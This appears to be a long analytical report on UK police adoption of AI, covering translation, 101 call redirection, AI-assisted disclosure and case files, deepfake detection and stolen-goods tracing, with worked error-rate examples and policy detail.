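The size of the translation is hard to believe. A novel of 80,000 words has about 450,000 characters, so half a million novels would contain some 225 billion. That is more than 200 times everything TOEX had translated by mid-2025, and it would have cost nearly £1.9m at TOEX's early rate. More likely, somebody converted the storage size of the downloaded data into e-books. An e-book file often takes up one or two megabytes, so 500,000 of them would fill between half a terabyte and a terabyte, about as much as a few modern phones can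 hold. Most of the data would be photographs, video and app data, with much less text to translate.

The case may still have been a success. Investigators who cannot read Romanian could have found a useful message within hours instead of waiting weeks for a translator. But the public accounts report only the arrests. They do not mention charges or convictions, or whether a Romanian speaker checked the key messages before officers acted on them.

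### From a lead to evidence

A rough translation is often enough for finding leads. An officer can run a phone's entire contents through the software, search the English for names, places and money, and send the 50 most interesting messages to a human translator, who will correct most of the false leads. But nobody is likely to recheck a message that the software made seem innocent, so the police can miss evidence without noticing, as they can when searching CCTV. They may still find far more than they would have with no translation.

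In court, the defence can challenge the meaning of a single word, and the prosecution then needs a qualified person who can explain why they chose that translation. Software cannot give this evidence. In its launch announcement, the Home Office called independent testing vital for evidence translation because documents must be accurate enough "to stand up in court". Even a tool that does well in tests will get some sentences wrong, so a human translator should still check any passage on which a case depends.

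Police can arrest on reasonable suspicion, well before they have evidence fit for a trial, so a mistranslated message could lead them to hold the wrong person in a cell for a day. A sensible rule would be to have a human translator check the decisive messages before an arrest, unless someone is in immediate danger. The check would take about an hour, and police would still keep most of the time saved by AI translation.

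Transcripts have a simpler safeguard, because anyone who doubts a word can listen to the recording. The risk grows when officers use software to turn an interview into a written statement for court, because everyone may then read only the statement.

### Emergency and non-emergency calls

At the launch, the government announced £16.5m for contact with the public. The money pays for software that transcribes 999 (emergency) and 101 calls, links reports that may be connected, and sends non-police calls elsewhere. During a call, a transcript can spare the handler from typing notes. The handler still hears the caller, so they may notice if the transcript changes "fifteen" to "fifty" in an address.

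The call-sorting part is the furthest advanced. As the Home Office's *AI to slash 101 wait times and free vital police time* explained in August 2026, about four million of the 20 million calls to 101 each year are meant for other organisations, such as councils or the power-cut helpline. The Home Office and the NPCC developed a system with Vodafone, backed by £1.4m of government money, to redirect these calls before they join the queue:

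1. The caller says why they are ringing, and an AI model matches this to a list of likely reasons.
2. The system tells the caller what it has understood, and the caller accepts or rejects it.
3. If the reason is a broad one, the system asks extra questions to check whether anyone is at risk.
4. It redirects calls that are not for the police. If there is any doubt, or the caller asks for a person, the call goes to a police handler.

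The Home Office estimated that this would save forces up to £8.5m a year. In June Jones had spoken of sending 60% of non-police calls to the right agency. If that is still the aim, the system would redirect 2.4 million calls a year, saving about £3.50 per call.

Cumbria Police started using the system on 18 August. The force's commissioner predicted that it would "dramatically" cut calls to the 101 number, which average 325 a day. If Cumbria is typical of the country, about 65 of those calls are meant for someone else, and redirecting 60% of them would cut the daily total by 39, or 12%.

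The Home Office said that 15 forces had piloted the system and that it had tested the software with different accents and ways of phrasing a problem. It published no error rates. The most serious error would be to send away someone who needs the police, such as a caller who complains about noise next door when the noise is an assault. If the software misclassified 1% of the 16 million genuine police calls, it would offer 160,000 callers a year the wrong service. Most would presumably reject the offer, but people who are frightened or who speak little English may be less likely to. The pilots should have shown how often this happened, and forces need that figure more than the number of fly-tipping reports diverted.

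Some forces have gone further and used AI to converse with the public. eWeek's *UK Police Turn to AI Chatbots to Ease Demand on Non-Emergency Calls* (November 2025) reported that Staffordshire Police planned to introduce an AI system called Agentforce in early 2026, after similar trials for non-emergency contact in Thames Valley and in Hampshire and the Isle of Wight. In *Police use of artificial intelligence (AI)*, the government stated that it "does not currently support" police using AI to answer 999 calls. Under that position, police could still use AI to transcribe a 999 call as long as a person answers it. The word "currently" leaves room for a change of policy, and the factsheet gives no test that the technology would have to pass first.

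### PoliceAI's own pilots

PoliceAI did not build the programme's language tools or the 101 system, though Murray publicly welcomed the 101 system. In its first year the centre was to pilot transcription and translation "for wider rollout in future years", a slower timetable than for case-file and disclosure assistants. By early December 2026 it had apparently published no results, and it had not said which forces were taking part or which languages the pilots covered.

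## Sorting digital evidence, disclosing it and preparing case files

After officers search the footage and translate the messages, they have to work out what the material proves and list whatever they don't intend to use. They then put together the file a prosecutor uses to decide whether to charge anyone. PoliceAI's pilots in up to ten forces concern this work.

### From a seized phone to a charging decision

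In an invented case, eleven homeowners complain that a roofer took their deposits and never turned up. Police arrest him for fraud and seize two phones and a laptop. The prosecution will have to prove that he was dishonest, not just disorganised or short of money.

Technicians first copy data from the devices. The rules on extraction allow them to take only what they need for reasonable lines of inquiry. About 20,000 devices may be awaiting analysis at any time, according to the Home Office's *Modernising the Criminal Disclosure Regime* (2026), and software that reads documents quickly does not shorten that backlog.

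Officers then pick out the relevant material. The law defines this broadly, as anything that appears to have some bearing on the offence, the suspect or the surrounding circumstances, unless it could not affect the case. Some of this material becomes evidence. A disclosure officer lists the rest, called "unused material", on one of two schedules. The defence normally receives the schedule of non-sensitive items, but it does not receive the schedule of sensitive items, which might include an informant's name.

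Each entry has to describe the item well enough for a prosecutor to judge whether to look at it. For example, an entry could read "Messages with a tile supplier, 3 to 9 March, about an order for 14 Mill Lane", but not just "Messages, various". The disclosure officer also has to point out anything that might help the defence, and the prosecutor decides what to hand over.

Finally, the investigator sends the case file to the Crown Prosecution Service (CPS), which decides whether the evidence offers a realistic prospect of conviction and whether a prosecution is in the public interest. Police often have to prepare the schedules and redact the file before that decision, so they do this work even if the CPS then drops the case. The CPS says preparing schedules early has significant benefits in some types of case. In HMCPSI and HMICFRS's *Joint Case Building Inspection Report* (2025), however,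 the chief inspectors of the police and the prosecution service wrote that recent changes to disclosure and case building had made the work less efficient and increased tension between police and prosecutors.

### The 1996 law, and why one document matters

The Criminal Procedure and Investigations Act 1996 followed a series of miscarriages of justice in which the defence had never seen material that would have helped it. Under the Act and its Code of Practice, police must follow reasonable lines of inquiry, whether they point towards or away from a suspect, and must record and keep what they find. The prosecution must disclose any unused item that might reasonably be considered capable of undermining its case or assisting the defence. This duty lasts throughout the trial, and the items it covers can change when the defence explains which facts it disputes.

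That test requires judging what an item means in a particular case, which was manageable when an investigation produced only a box or two of documents. According to the Home Office's *AI to speed up justice under major disclosure reforms*, an average fraud case now contains more than four million documents. This must be an average for large investigations, such as those of the Serious Fraud Office, because a case about a stolen bank card would not produce that many. At one minute per document, reading four million would take one officer, working full time, about 33 years.

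Most of the roofer's 500,000 documents don't matter, but a document's importance has little to do with its length or how many others resemble it. Suppose one is a message ordering tiles for a complainant's house the day after she paid, which suggests that he meant to do the job. If the message is found during the trial, the judge may have to adjourn or discharge the jury, or the prosecution may drop the case. If it is found after he has been convicted, the Court of Appeal may quash the conviction.

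In December 2017, the trial of Liam Allan, a student accused of rape, collapsed after the defence received messages from the complainant's phone that undermined her account. The police had collected the messages but had not disclosed them earlier.

### How software ranks, groups and summarises documents

Review software usually starts by extracting the text, dates and names, removing exact copies and grouping emails by conversation. These steps can considerably reduce the amount of material to review, and they need little AI.

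An officer starts ranking the remaining documents by marking a few hundred as relevant or irrelevant. A model learns which words and patterns distinguish the two, then scores the other documents and lists them from highest to lowest. The officer marks some of the top documents, the model adjusts to the corrections, and the process repeats until new batches contain almost nothing relevant. With a language model, the officer can instead describe the issues, such as "deposits, materials or start dates for these eleven addresses", and have the model score each document against that description.

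Grouping software converts each document into a long list of numbers, so that documents on similar subjects have similar lists, and then groups the documents whose lists are most alike. The officer might find 40,000 messages about football, read a few dozen and set the group aside. This is sensible, but the officer could miss a relevant message, such as one in which the roofer's brother asks about Saturday's match and whether the tiles for Mill Lane have arrived.

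A language model can also draft the entries on a schedule. *LLM Evaluation* (Ogbonna, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) lists sorting information and writing summaries for charging decisions among the possible police uses of these models. A model may invent something, but an omission can do as much harm and is harder to notice. For example, "Messages with a supplier about late payments" may accurately describe a conversation in which the roofer also orders the tiles, but a prosecutor who relies on that description has no reason to open the messages.

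When used for disclosure, any of these methods may also miss documents that help the defence. An investigator who suspects fraud will probably train the software on documents that look like fraud. Those that help the defence may look quite different, and the investigator may not know what the defence will be. The force should therefore run the search again when the defence sets out its case, with examples or instructions that reflect it. Software can do this overnight, whereas a team of officers would have to start again from the beginning.

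Computer Weekly's *Inside police plans to share intelligence and crime data across the UK* (2026) reported in July that tools under development with Palantir, an American data company, would let investigators use AI to analyse data extracted from mobile phones. The report was separate from the announcements about PoliceAI's pilots, so it doesn't establish that forces are using Palantir's tools in them.

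### A search of 500,000 documents

In this illustrative example, 5,000 of the roofer's 500,000 documents are relevant. The software has 95% recall and 50% precision, so it flags 9,500 documents and misses 250 relevant ones.

| | Relevant | Irrelevant | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged for reading | 4,750 | 4,750 | 9,500 |
| Rejected | 250 | 490,250 | 490,500 |

At a minute per document, an officer could read the flagged documents in about 158 hours, roughly a month of full-time work. Reading everything would take more than four years. The saving would still be large if precision were only 25% and the officer had to read 19,000 documents.

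The drawback is that 250 relevant documents end up in the rejected pile. Most would probably make no difference to the trial. But suppose that 50 of the 5,000 relevant documents meet the test for disclosure. If the software has a 95% chance of finding each of these, independently of the others, it has only an 8% chance of finding all 50 (0.95 to the power of 50) and will miss two or three on average. Even with a recall of 99%, it would have a 39% chance of missing at least one.

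The officer will also misjudge some documents the software flags. If the officer recognises 95% of the relevant ones, the recall of the whole process falls to about 90%, and a test of the software alone would not reveal this.

In a real case, nobody knows that the software has missed 250 relevant documents. The force can estimate the number by having someone read a random sample of what the software rejected, then scaling up the number of relevant documents found to the full set of rejected documents. Preferably, the reader does not know how the software scored each document.

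Misses are hard to estimate from a sample because they are so rare, about one in every 1,960 rejected documents. A sample of 1,000 rejected documents would contain no misses about 60% of the time. An officer who found none could be 95% confident only that the software had missed fewer than about 1,500 documents in total, so recall could be as low as 76%. A sample of 10,000 would typically contain about five misses, which would put the total between 80 and 570 and recall between 89% and 98%.

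So a decent check in this example would involve more reading than the flagged pile. Even then, the officer would read 19,500 documents, less than 4% of the total, and a force could limit the full check to serious cases or to the first few cases after it introduced a tool. Sampling measures how often the software goes wrong, but it probably won't find the tile order, so officers should also run targeted searches of the rejected pile, such as for every complainant's name and address.

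### Would officers do better by hand?

The strongest argument for AI review is that no one will read 500,000 documents carefully. Without AI, an officer would probably search for keywords and list the rest in bulk. A search for "tiles" would miss "tiels", a photograph of an order form or a message that said "got your stuff for Mill Ln". Officers also get tired, and will probably read the last thousand documents of a long week less carefully than the first.

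The government research report *Progression of cases submitted by the police to the CPS* attributed some of the problems with case files to disagreements between the lead investigator and the individual prosecutor about what was relevant and central to charging. Anyone testing an AI tool for this work therefore has to decide whose judgement to treat as correct.

Software at least applies the same model to every document, and a force can keep a record of the settings. It may also be fairer to defendants if, as the government hopes, they receive useful material earlier. But while one tired officer affects one case, a weakness in a national tool could affect thousands in the same way.

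IBTimes UK's *UK Police Were Found Using AI in Court Statements* (2026) reports that PoliceAI's interim director, Alex Murray, had stopped some forces from using unassessed tools for court statements, but saw more promise in using AI to process large volumes of digital evidence. He also wanted technology in criminal justice to be accurate "beyond reasonable doubt", but that is a standard of proof for a jury and does not translate into a level of recall. The Home Office's response on disclosure set no minimum recall for software and gave no error rate for officers reviewing documents by hand, so it is hard to tell how good a tool must be to improve on current practice.

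Defence lawyers, by contrast, are concerned about whether they will be able to challenge the search. Law360's *AI Disclosure Reforms May Shift UK Fraud Fight Tactics* reported that experts expected the reforms to change what prosecutors and defence lawyers argue about. The defence can ask for the list of words used in a keyword search and suggest others. But a ranking model's results depend on the examples that an officer marked, the software version and the score at which the officer stopped reading. The defence has little basis for a challenge unless the prosecution discloses these details.

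Sir Brian Leveson, a retired senior judge who reviewed the criminal courts for the government, proposed in February 2026 that the defence should be able to suggest search terms for unused material, subject to a judge's decision, and see the results. Ministers accepted the principle and acknowledged that AI might otherwise make the prosecution's decisions less transparent, but said they needed to work out how the idea would operate with AI tools. In one workable version, the defence would describe what it wanted in plain language and the prosecution would run that description through the same model.

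Lawyers can make only limited use of a right to scrutinise the search if they are not paid for the time it takes. The government has funded legal aid for discussions before charge since 2021, but admits that few lawyers claim it.

### The Fisher review

Jonathan Fisher KC, a senior barrister, examined these issues in *Disclosure in the Digital Age* (2025), an independent review for the Home Office that made 45 recommendations. *Disclosure in the digital age*, by Swift, Kelly and Bhadelia, explains that he found the structure of the 1996 regime sound. He also rejected the "keys to the warehouse" approach, which Peters & Peters' *Disclosure in the digital age* (2025) describes as giving defendants full access to the prosecution's unfiltered data. That approach would remove the risk that police overlook something, but it would expose the private lives of everyone who appears in the data and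 leave the defence to search it.

The government responded on 14 July 2026, six days before the change of Prime Minister. It accepted 35 of the 45 recommendations, according to Police Professional's *Home Office backs AI-assisted disclosure reforms to reduce police bureaucracy* (2026). That count must include many partial acceptances, because in the detailed response ministers agreed to only about a dozen without substantial qualification. They accepted others "in principle", in part or subject to a pilot.

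| Proposal | Government's answer | What would have to change |
|---|---|---|
| State that officers need not review every item by hand | Agreed | Code of Practice |
| Let officers list files by metadata, such as date, sender and file type | Agreed | Code of Practice |
| Use AI to help write schedules | Agreed with changes, starting with pilots | Working practice; Fisher also wanted the Code changed |
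| Tell the defence which technology the prosecution used and how it checked it | Agreed in principle | Possibly the Criminal Procedure Rules |
| Create an intensive disclosure regime | Will explore a pilot | Criminal Procedure Rules |
| Let police send unredacted files to the CPS for charging | Not adopted | Major changes to data protection and human rights law |

In its announcement, the Home Office spoke of "legislating to allow the use of AI", but in the response itself it promised to amend the Code to "make clear" that officers may lawfully use technology to find and review relevant material. This suggests that it was clarifying the law more than creating a new permission. The Home Secretary can revise the Code by an order put before Parliament, without a new Act. An independent committee makes the Criminal Procedure Rules, so the government can only invite it to change them.

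The announcement also exaggerated the present burden by claiming that officers have to write a summary for every file that could be relevant. The Attorney General's Guidelines, which tell police and prosecutors how to apply the Act, already encourage "block listing", where a large group of similar items gets a single entry. Officers still have to describe separately any item in the group that might meet the disclosure test.

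#### How the intensive regime would work

The proposed intensive disclosure regime is for the most serious, complex or data-heavy Crown Court cases:

1. At the first main Crown Court hearing, the judge listens to both sides and decides whether the case qualifies.
2. The prosecution updates its disclosure management document, a written plan of how it will search and review the material, with full details of any advanced software and how it has set it up.
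3. The defence replies in writing. It identifies the disputed issues, objects to search methods or proposes further material for review.
4. The judge holds a disclosure hearing to settle the disagreements and decide what information about the software, or access to it, the defence will get. New Law Journal's *Disclosure recommendations for data-heavy cases* puts this about four weeks later.

This would answer many of the defence's objections, because the parties would argue about the search before the trial, while there was still time to run it again. It would use court time and add to lawyers' fees, so it makes sense for a company fraud but probably not for an ordinary burglary. But the police will use AI in ordinary cases too, and in those the defence would depend on what the standard disclosure document contained.

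Fisher wanted an officer to certify in each Crown Court case that the software was correctly set up and competently used. After police and prosecutors raised concerns about personal certification, the government preferred to refer to an organisation's general process for checking its tools. General checks can establish that a tool works, but not that the officer in the roofer's case gave it good examples or stopped reading at a sensible point. A short automatic log of the settings, with the result of checking a sample of the rejected material, would provide that evidence without making one officer vouch for a complicated model.

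Ministers also altered Fisher's proposed working group on disclosure technology, which would have brought together police, prosecutors, defence lawyers and judges. They plan a forum with two groups instead. In one, police and other operational bodies will discuss performance and standards for setting up tools. In the other, which is meant to promote transparency and confidence, defence and judicial representatives will join police and prosecutors. Both groups are supposed to help agree measures of accuracy, but the defence could easily end up hearing about standards only after others have written them.

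#### Since July

The decisions that matter most to the courts were on hold until the government responded in full to Leveson, who had suggested holding the first main Crown Court hearing later. *Government to work with profession in reshaping criminal law market* (Hilborne, 2026) reported that in October the government accepted another of his recommendations, on the market for criminal legal aid. It is not clear whether it has also settled the timing of hearings. By early December there was no public sign of a revised Code of Practice, a start date for a pilot of the intensive regime or the promised protocol on AI in disclosure. The police and the CPS have a joint operating procedure for using AI in investigations, and the government intends the protocol to build on it.

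### What AI could save of 532,000 hours

The Home Office supported its case with an estimate that officers spent about 532,000 hours in 2022/23 on disclosure work and case files that the CPS later assessed as requiring no further action. It attributed the estimate to the *Policing Productivity Review*. At the government's rate of 2,000 hours per officer, 532,000 hours is the working time of 266 officers, or about 9% of the six million hours the government expects AI to free each year.

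Not all of those hours are wasted, because prosecutors need a reasonably complete file to recognise that a case is too weak to charge, and the work sometimes clears an innocent person. AI could reduce the time officers spend sorting documents, drafting schedules and chasing missing forms. It could also prompt an officer to get a crucial statement before building the rest of the file, or to recognise that the statement will never come and stop. It could not fix the problem when the complainant has withdrawn or the evidence was always weak. Officers would still have to read the important documents and answer for what they send.

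If assistants cut the work on these files by an illustrative 30%, forces would save about 160,000 hours, equivalent to 80 officers. The total benefit could be considerably larger, because the same tools would also save time on files that do lead to charges, which the 532,000 hours exclude.

Some of the hours may be spent on redaction, for which the police would need a different tool. In an answer about redacting files for the CPS, published in Parallel Parliament's *Crown Prosecution Service* (2025), Jones cited the same review's estimate that forces could save over 200,000 hours. It is unclear how far the two figures overlap.

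Changing the rules could save time without any AI. Since 2020 the Attorney General's Guidelines have contained a "rebuttable presumption" that certain categories of material are likely to meet the disclosure test, so officers prepare and redact that material early. Leveson wanted to abolish the presumption, subject to pilots. A pilot in Merseyside and Cheshire is trying a simpler approach in domestic abuse cases, and another in the south-east uses a shorter list of categories. The Home Office reported early signs that the Merseyside and Cheshire pilot is saving time for both police and prosecutors. It declined to abolish the presumption for now because officers might then overlook material that they ought to disclose. If a force adopts simpler rules and an AI assistant in the same year, an evaluation will have to separate the two effects to avoid attributing time saved by the rule change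 to the software.

### Checking the case file

The NPCC described PoliceAI's case-file assistant only briefly, as a tool to "prepare and quality-check" files. Such an assistant can make two different kinds of check.

The simpler check compares the case file with a list of what the offence requires. For an assault, the list might include the victim's statement, photographs of the injuries, a record of the suspect interview and both schedules of unused material. Fixed rules can make this comparison without a language model if the force labels each item correctly. If somebody has saved the victim's statement as "scan0047", a model may have to read the scan to identify it.

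The second check compares the documents with each other. A language model could flag that the victim mentions a neighbour at the window but the file has no statement from a neighbour, or that two witnesses give different dates. These prompts are useful, and an experienced sergeant with enough time would make the same points. But the model cannot find a gap that leaves no trace in the file, such as missing footage when nobody wrote down that the pub had a camera.

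If an assistant raises 20 queries on every file and only two are useful, officers will soon start dismissing them without reading them. A message that a file is "complete" should mean only that the expected items are present, since a complete file can still be inaccurate or one-sided.

The risk is greater when the assistant writes part of the file. Police Professional's *Why police have been told to pause their use of AI* (2026) reports that a detective in Derbyshire faces a criminal investigation over allegations of using a chatbot to produce case paperwork. An approved assistant should show which document supports each sentence of a summary, so that the officer can check the summary quickly.

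The courts are also piloting AI that summarises prosecution cases and helps with early sorting. In time, an officer might use one AI tool to summarise the messages and another to summarise the file, and court staff might use a third to summarise what the prosecution sends. If the first summary leaves out the tile order, the later ones will lack it too unless somebody goes back to the messages.

Improving police records may help as much as improving AI models. The government plans to replace the old police forms with a Digital Case File, in which each piece of information has its own field. Software can check such a file more reliably than a folder of scanned forms. The government is also considering prompts that would help officers list the right material in simpler cases.

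### Which forces are testing the tools

By early December 2026, the government and PoliceAI had apparently not named the forces in the pilots or the products they were using, or published any results. It is unclear from public statements whether the case-file assistant is part of the pilots in up to ten forces or has a separate trial, though the target for both is a national rollout in 2027.

The Police Chief Scientific Adviser's STAR fund paid for an earlier trial of AI summaries of case files, according to the government's factsheet, *Police use of artificial intelligence (AI)*. OPCSA's *2024/2025 Police STAR Fund* describes a project on AI assistants involving South Yorkshire Police, which may be the same trial. Neither document shows that South Yorkshire has joined the new pilots.

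In its July response, the Home Office promised to test schedule-writing tools in real working conditions and confirm that their results were accurate before any wider adoption. As with CCTV, the forces would need some material that people had reviewed in full, and a few thousand documents from closed cases would be enough. They would also need to report recall separately for items that helped the defence, because a tool could find 95% of all relevant material and still miss many of the few documents that the 1996 Act was meant to have disclosed.

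## Detecting deepfakes and tracing stolen goods

At PoliceAI's launch, Jones said people had started using deepfakes to support false alibis and delay investigations. She also described offenders using "nudification" apps, which turn ordinary photographs into fake nudes. The centre is supposed to help forces deal with both. It also has a smaller, largely unrelated project on stolen tools and shoplifted goods.

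### The Threat Hub

The Policing AI Threat Hub, which the NPCC calls the PoliceAI Threat Hub or PATH, coordinates the police response to criminal use of AI. According to the government's factsheet, *Police use of artificial intelligence (AI)*, the Hub will improve training and guidance, help forces record AI-enabled crime, protect the courts from AI-generated evidence and look for reliable detection tools. techUK's *A new chapter for AI in policing* described PoliceAI as still "standing up" the Hub team at the launch.

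The other jobs depend on recording when AI was used in a crime. If a fraudster clones a woman's voice and persuades her father to send £3,000, the force records a fraud. Unless an officer also marks the record to show that AI was involved, nobody can count such cases or tell which forces need training. Some victims will never realise that the voice was fake, so even good records will undercount these crimes. The number of recorded cases will probably rise at first simply because officers have started marking them.

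The government estimates that people shared eight million deepfakes in 2025, up from 500,000 in 2023. *Government leads global fight against deepfake threats*, which gives these figures, does not explain how the government reached them or say how many of the deepfakes were criminal, so the figures are little help to a police force trying to predict its caseload.

The College of Policing's *New training available on deepfake content* describes a course on fake images and sound that is open to all forces. A separate College programme developed the course, so the Hub may not have contributed to it. It isn't clear which detection tools, if any, the Hub had supplied to forces by December 2026.

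### How detectors work

Many detectors look for traces that the generating software leaves in a file. A camera's sensor adds faint noise across the whole picture. A generated image may have noise that is too regular, or that changes abruptly around a face someone has pasted in. People can't usually see this, so developers train a model on many real and fake files to tell them apart. The model gives each new file a score, and the user chooses the score above which to treat a file as suspect.

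A detector can also check whether parts of a recording are consistent with each other. Speakers close their lips to make the sounds *p*, *b* and *m*, so a video of someone saying "maybe" with an open mouth is suspicious. A voice with no echo in a tiled kitchen is also suspicious.

Another approach is to check the file's history. Some cameras and editing programs attach a digitally signed record of how a file was made and changed, and some AI companies put an invisible watermark in their models' output. A valid signature is good evidence of where a file came from, but a missing one means very little, because most genuine files never had one and many websites strip such records on upload. These checks may become more important as fakes improve. The National's *Dubai Police says deepfakes getting harder to detect* (2026) reported in October on a police study that stressed the need to verify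 a file's origin and integrity.

### Why they do worse in practice

A deepfake detector learns the traces that generators left in its training data, and a new generator may leave different ones. Developers can retrain the detector, but only after they collect enough of the new fakes.

Messaging apps also make detection harder because they compress videos by discarding fine detail, which is where many of the traces are. The News Media Coalition's *Deepfakes at industrial scale* warns that even strong detectors can struggle once someone has compressed, re-uploaded or subtly edited a file. Police will often have to work with such files, because a victim may have only a screenshot of a forwarded copy.

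Public benchmarks show the same weakness. In a 2020 Facebook contest, the best score was about 83% on the public test videos but only 65% on a hidden set. A later benchmark, Deepfake-Eval-2024, includes fakes that circulated online in 2024. Open-source detectors did far worse on these than on older test sets. Commercial detectors did better but fell short of human forensic analysts.

The Home Office is running its own evaluation of deepfake detectors with several other departments and the Alan Turing Institute, the national institute for data science and AI. According to *Science-led collaboration against deepfakes*, published in February 2026, it is testing them on impersonation, fraud and non-consensual sexual images, and will use the results to set standards for industry. By early December it had apparently not published any.

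The government also funded a Deepfake Detection Challenge, which combined benchmark tests with a live event in January, according to CREST's *UK Home Office Deepfake Detection Challenge*. Microsoft hosted the four-day event, where more than 350 people, including Interpol staff, tried to distinguish real, fake and partly altered media in scenarios such as identifying victims and investigating organised crime. The government's announcement gave no scores, so police forces cannot use it to estimate the error rate they should expect.

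### Ten fakes in a thousand files

Even a fairly accurate detector can produce mostly false alarms when fakes are rare. If 10 of 1,000 files are fake, a detector that catches 90% of fakes and wrongly flags 5% of genuine files would flag 9 fakes and about 50 genuine files.

| | Fake | Genuine | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 9 | about 50 | about 59 |
| Not flagged | 1 | about 940 | about 941 |

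Only about 15% of the flagged files are fake, so an officer who treated every flag as proof would usually be wrong.

The same detector is much more useful if officers test only files they already have reason to doubt. Suppose half of 1,000 such files are fake. The detector now flags 450 fakes and 25 genuine files, so about 95% of its flags are correct. But it misses 50 fakes, so nearly one in ten of the files it clears is fake.

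A force therefore needs to know how common fakes are among the files it tests, as well as the detector's error rates. It would need a false-flag rate far below 5% to screen every incoming video. At 0.1%, the detector in the first example would wrongly flag about one genuine file.

### Intimate images

Detectors are of limited use in cases of intimate-image abuse, because a woman usually knows that she never posed for the picture, and sharing it without her consent is a crime whether it is real or fake. Detection matters more if police need to prove that a suspect created a fake, or if he claims that the picture is a genuine photograph she sent him. It also matters in child abuse investigations, where a genuine image may show a child who needs rescuing. If a detector wrongly flagged a real recording of an assault as fake, police might tell the victim so, which could do her serious harm.

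Finding out who made a deepfake is often harder than detecting it. In October, IBTimes UK's *The Law Caught Up With AI Deepfakes* (2026) said that several investigations into images made with Grok, a chatbot available on the social network X, had stalled. Police reportedly could not identify suspects, obtain information from X or pursue people abroad. A detector would not remove any of those obstacles. The article is a contributor's summary of an earlier report, so it is fairly weak evidence.

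Parliament has created several offences for these images and the tools that make them, though not all were in force when the government launched PoliceAI.

| Conduct | Status |
|---|---|
| Creating a fake intimate image of an adult without consent, or requesting one | In force since 6 February 2026 |
| Making, adapting or supplying a tool for creating fake intimate images | In force since 29 June 2026; up to three years in prison |
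| Making, possessing or supplying a tool for creating child sexual abuse images | Not in force in late August 2026; up to five years in prison |

The first date comes from the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 (Commencement No. 5) Regulations 2026*. The government's factsheet said the ban on nudification tools applied from May, but the official text of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* gives 29 June. It is unclear whether ministers have brought the child abuse image offence into force since August.

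The ban on nudification tools covers online services as well as programs. It applies if a reasonable person would think the developer made or supplied the tool for creating fake intimate images. Developers have a defence if they can prove they took all reasonable steps to stop people using the tool without the consent of the person shown. This defence could matter a great deal to companies whose general image generators can produce nudes, and the courts will have to decide which steps were reasonable.

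The offence also covers British people and companies acting abroad, but a foreign developer who works entirely overseas will be much harder to prosecute. Possessing a nudification tool is not an offence under this section, although the planned child abuse offence covers possession. The Home Office published guidance for police on the nudification ban, *Making or supplying purported intimate image generators* (2026), on 15 October, three and a half months after the ban took effect.

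### False alibis

Suppose a man suspected of a burglary at nine in the evening gives police a phone video of himself at a birthday dinner, with a clock showing nine. A detector might recognise the video if it were entirely generated. It could easily miss a real video in which he had altered only the clock, because so little of the picture would be artificial. If he had filmed a real dinner on a different night, there would be nothing artificial to detect, even though his alibi was false.

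Officers would learn more from his phone and the original file, the restaurant's CCTV, the bill and the other guests. These checks take time, which is presumably how a fake alibi delays an investigation. Officers should make the same checks if a detector flags the video, because a false flag could lead them to dismiss a true alibi.

Jones did not say how many fake alibis police had found. The government's evaluation covers impersonation, fraud and sexual images, and its published description does not mention alibis. PoliceAI would need to test a detector on ordinary phone videos with small alterations to find out whether it works on fake alibis.

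Defendants may also claim that genuine CCTV is fake. If five detectors each wrongly flagged 5% of genuine files, and their errors were independent, there would be a 23% chance that at least one flagged a given genuine recording. A defendant could then show the court only that result. Detectors trained on similar data would tend to make the same mistakes, so the real chance would probably be lower. Courts should still ask how many detectors someone tried, and what error rates each has on similar recordings.

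### Stolen tools and shoplifted goods

In *PoliceAI to speed up investigations and fight crime*, the government promised £1m to tackle tool theft and retail crime, or about £23,000 for each force if spread evenly. The NPCC also included bicycle theft in this work. In June, Jones said that "discovery work", an early stage to find out what is needed, had begun with the National Business Crime Centre and industry partners. It is unclear what police forces have received from the project since then.

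One part of it would connect police records to the databases where owners register their property. An owner might record a drill's serial number or mark the drill with a code. An officer who found the drill in a suspect's van or a police store could then search for the number or code and contact the owner. Jones pointed out that tradespeople need their tools back quickly because insurance claims take time.

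Matching recovered tools to their owners mostly needs ordinary database searches, with perhaps some image recognition to read a worn label. But many mass-produced tools carry no registered mark. Suppose police recover 100 tools, 20 of which were registered, and thieves have removed the marks from five of those 20. Even a perfect search could identify the owners of only 15. To return more, police would have to persuade more people to register their tools.

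The second part is searching for stolen goods online. Jones wants police to work with Google on software that finds listings with similar photographs, much as grouping software finds similar documents. It could work well for a bicycle with an unusual paint job or a toolbox covered in stickers. For a common cordless drill, it might return hundreds of listings for the same model without identifying the stolen one. A seller can also defeat it by using the manufacturer's photograph.

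Shoplifted goods are even harder to trace, since identical packets of razor blades carry the same barcode. Police may do better to look for suspicious sellers, such as someone with no obvious business who keeps offering dozens of sealed packets below the shop price. Some of these sellers will have legitimate surplus stock, so officers would need other evidence before accusing anyone.

Police may not be able to locate stolen goods by matching them to an online listing. The law firm DWF's guide for forces, *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, describes a new power to enter premises without a warrant when someone has located stolen goods electronically, for example by GPS, and the police need to act urgently. Police probably could not use this power based only on a photograph of a similar drill.

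The third part would use language models to analyse the free text in crime reports. An officer might write that thieves "peeled back the side door of a white Transit and took two Makita drills". A model can extract the type of van, the method and the brand of tool, and put them in separate columns. Analysts could then see whether thieves were targeting one type of van, and police could warn its owners or ask the manufacturer to strengthen the door.

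This may be the most promising part of the project, because it can tolerate some mistakes. If the model misreads one report in 50 at random, a clear pattern across 10,000 thefts will still be visible, although officers should read the original report before acting against a particular suspect. Consistent errors are more dangerous. If the model often missed the method of theft in short reports, forces whose officers write briefly would appear to have fewer thefts by that method. Analysts could detect this by reading a few hundred reports from different forces. But they could not correct for unreported thefts, which may be common among tradespeople who have no insurance and little hope of getting their tools back.

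## How the estimate of 3,000 officers was made

The government expects AI tools to free six million hours of police time a year, which it equates with the work of 3,000 full-time officers. To reach this figure, the Home Office started from a sum of money rather than adding up estimates of what each tool would save.

### Hours per pound

The Home Office explained its method in footnote 76 of the White Paper. Officials took results from AI pilots and from tools that forces already used, mostly for redacting and triaging files (sorting them by importance). They calculated the average hours saved per pound spent, then multiplied that by the spending the government had announced.

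IBTimes UK reported that the figure came from internal estimates of how much time police spend on administration. An estimate made that way would have had an upper limit, because AI can't save more hours of paperwork than officers spend on it. The actual estimate used a rate per pound, so it doubles if the budget doubles, even if there isn't enough paperwork left to save.

The Home Office did not publish the average, the list of pilots or the exact spending total it used. But working backwards from six million hours shows what average each possible spending total would imply.

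| Spending over three years | Hours freed each year per pound | Spending per annual hour freed |
|---|---|---|
| £75m (PoliceAI) | 0.080 | £12.50 |
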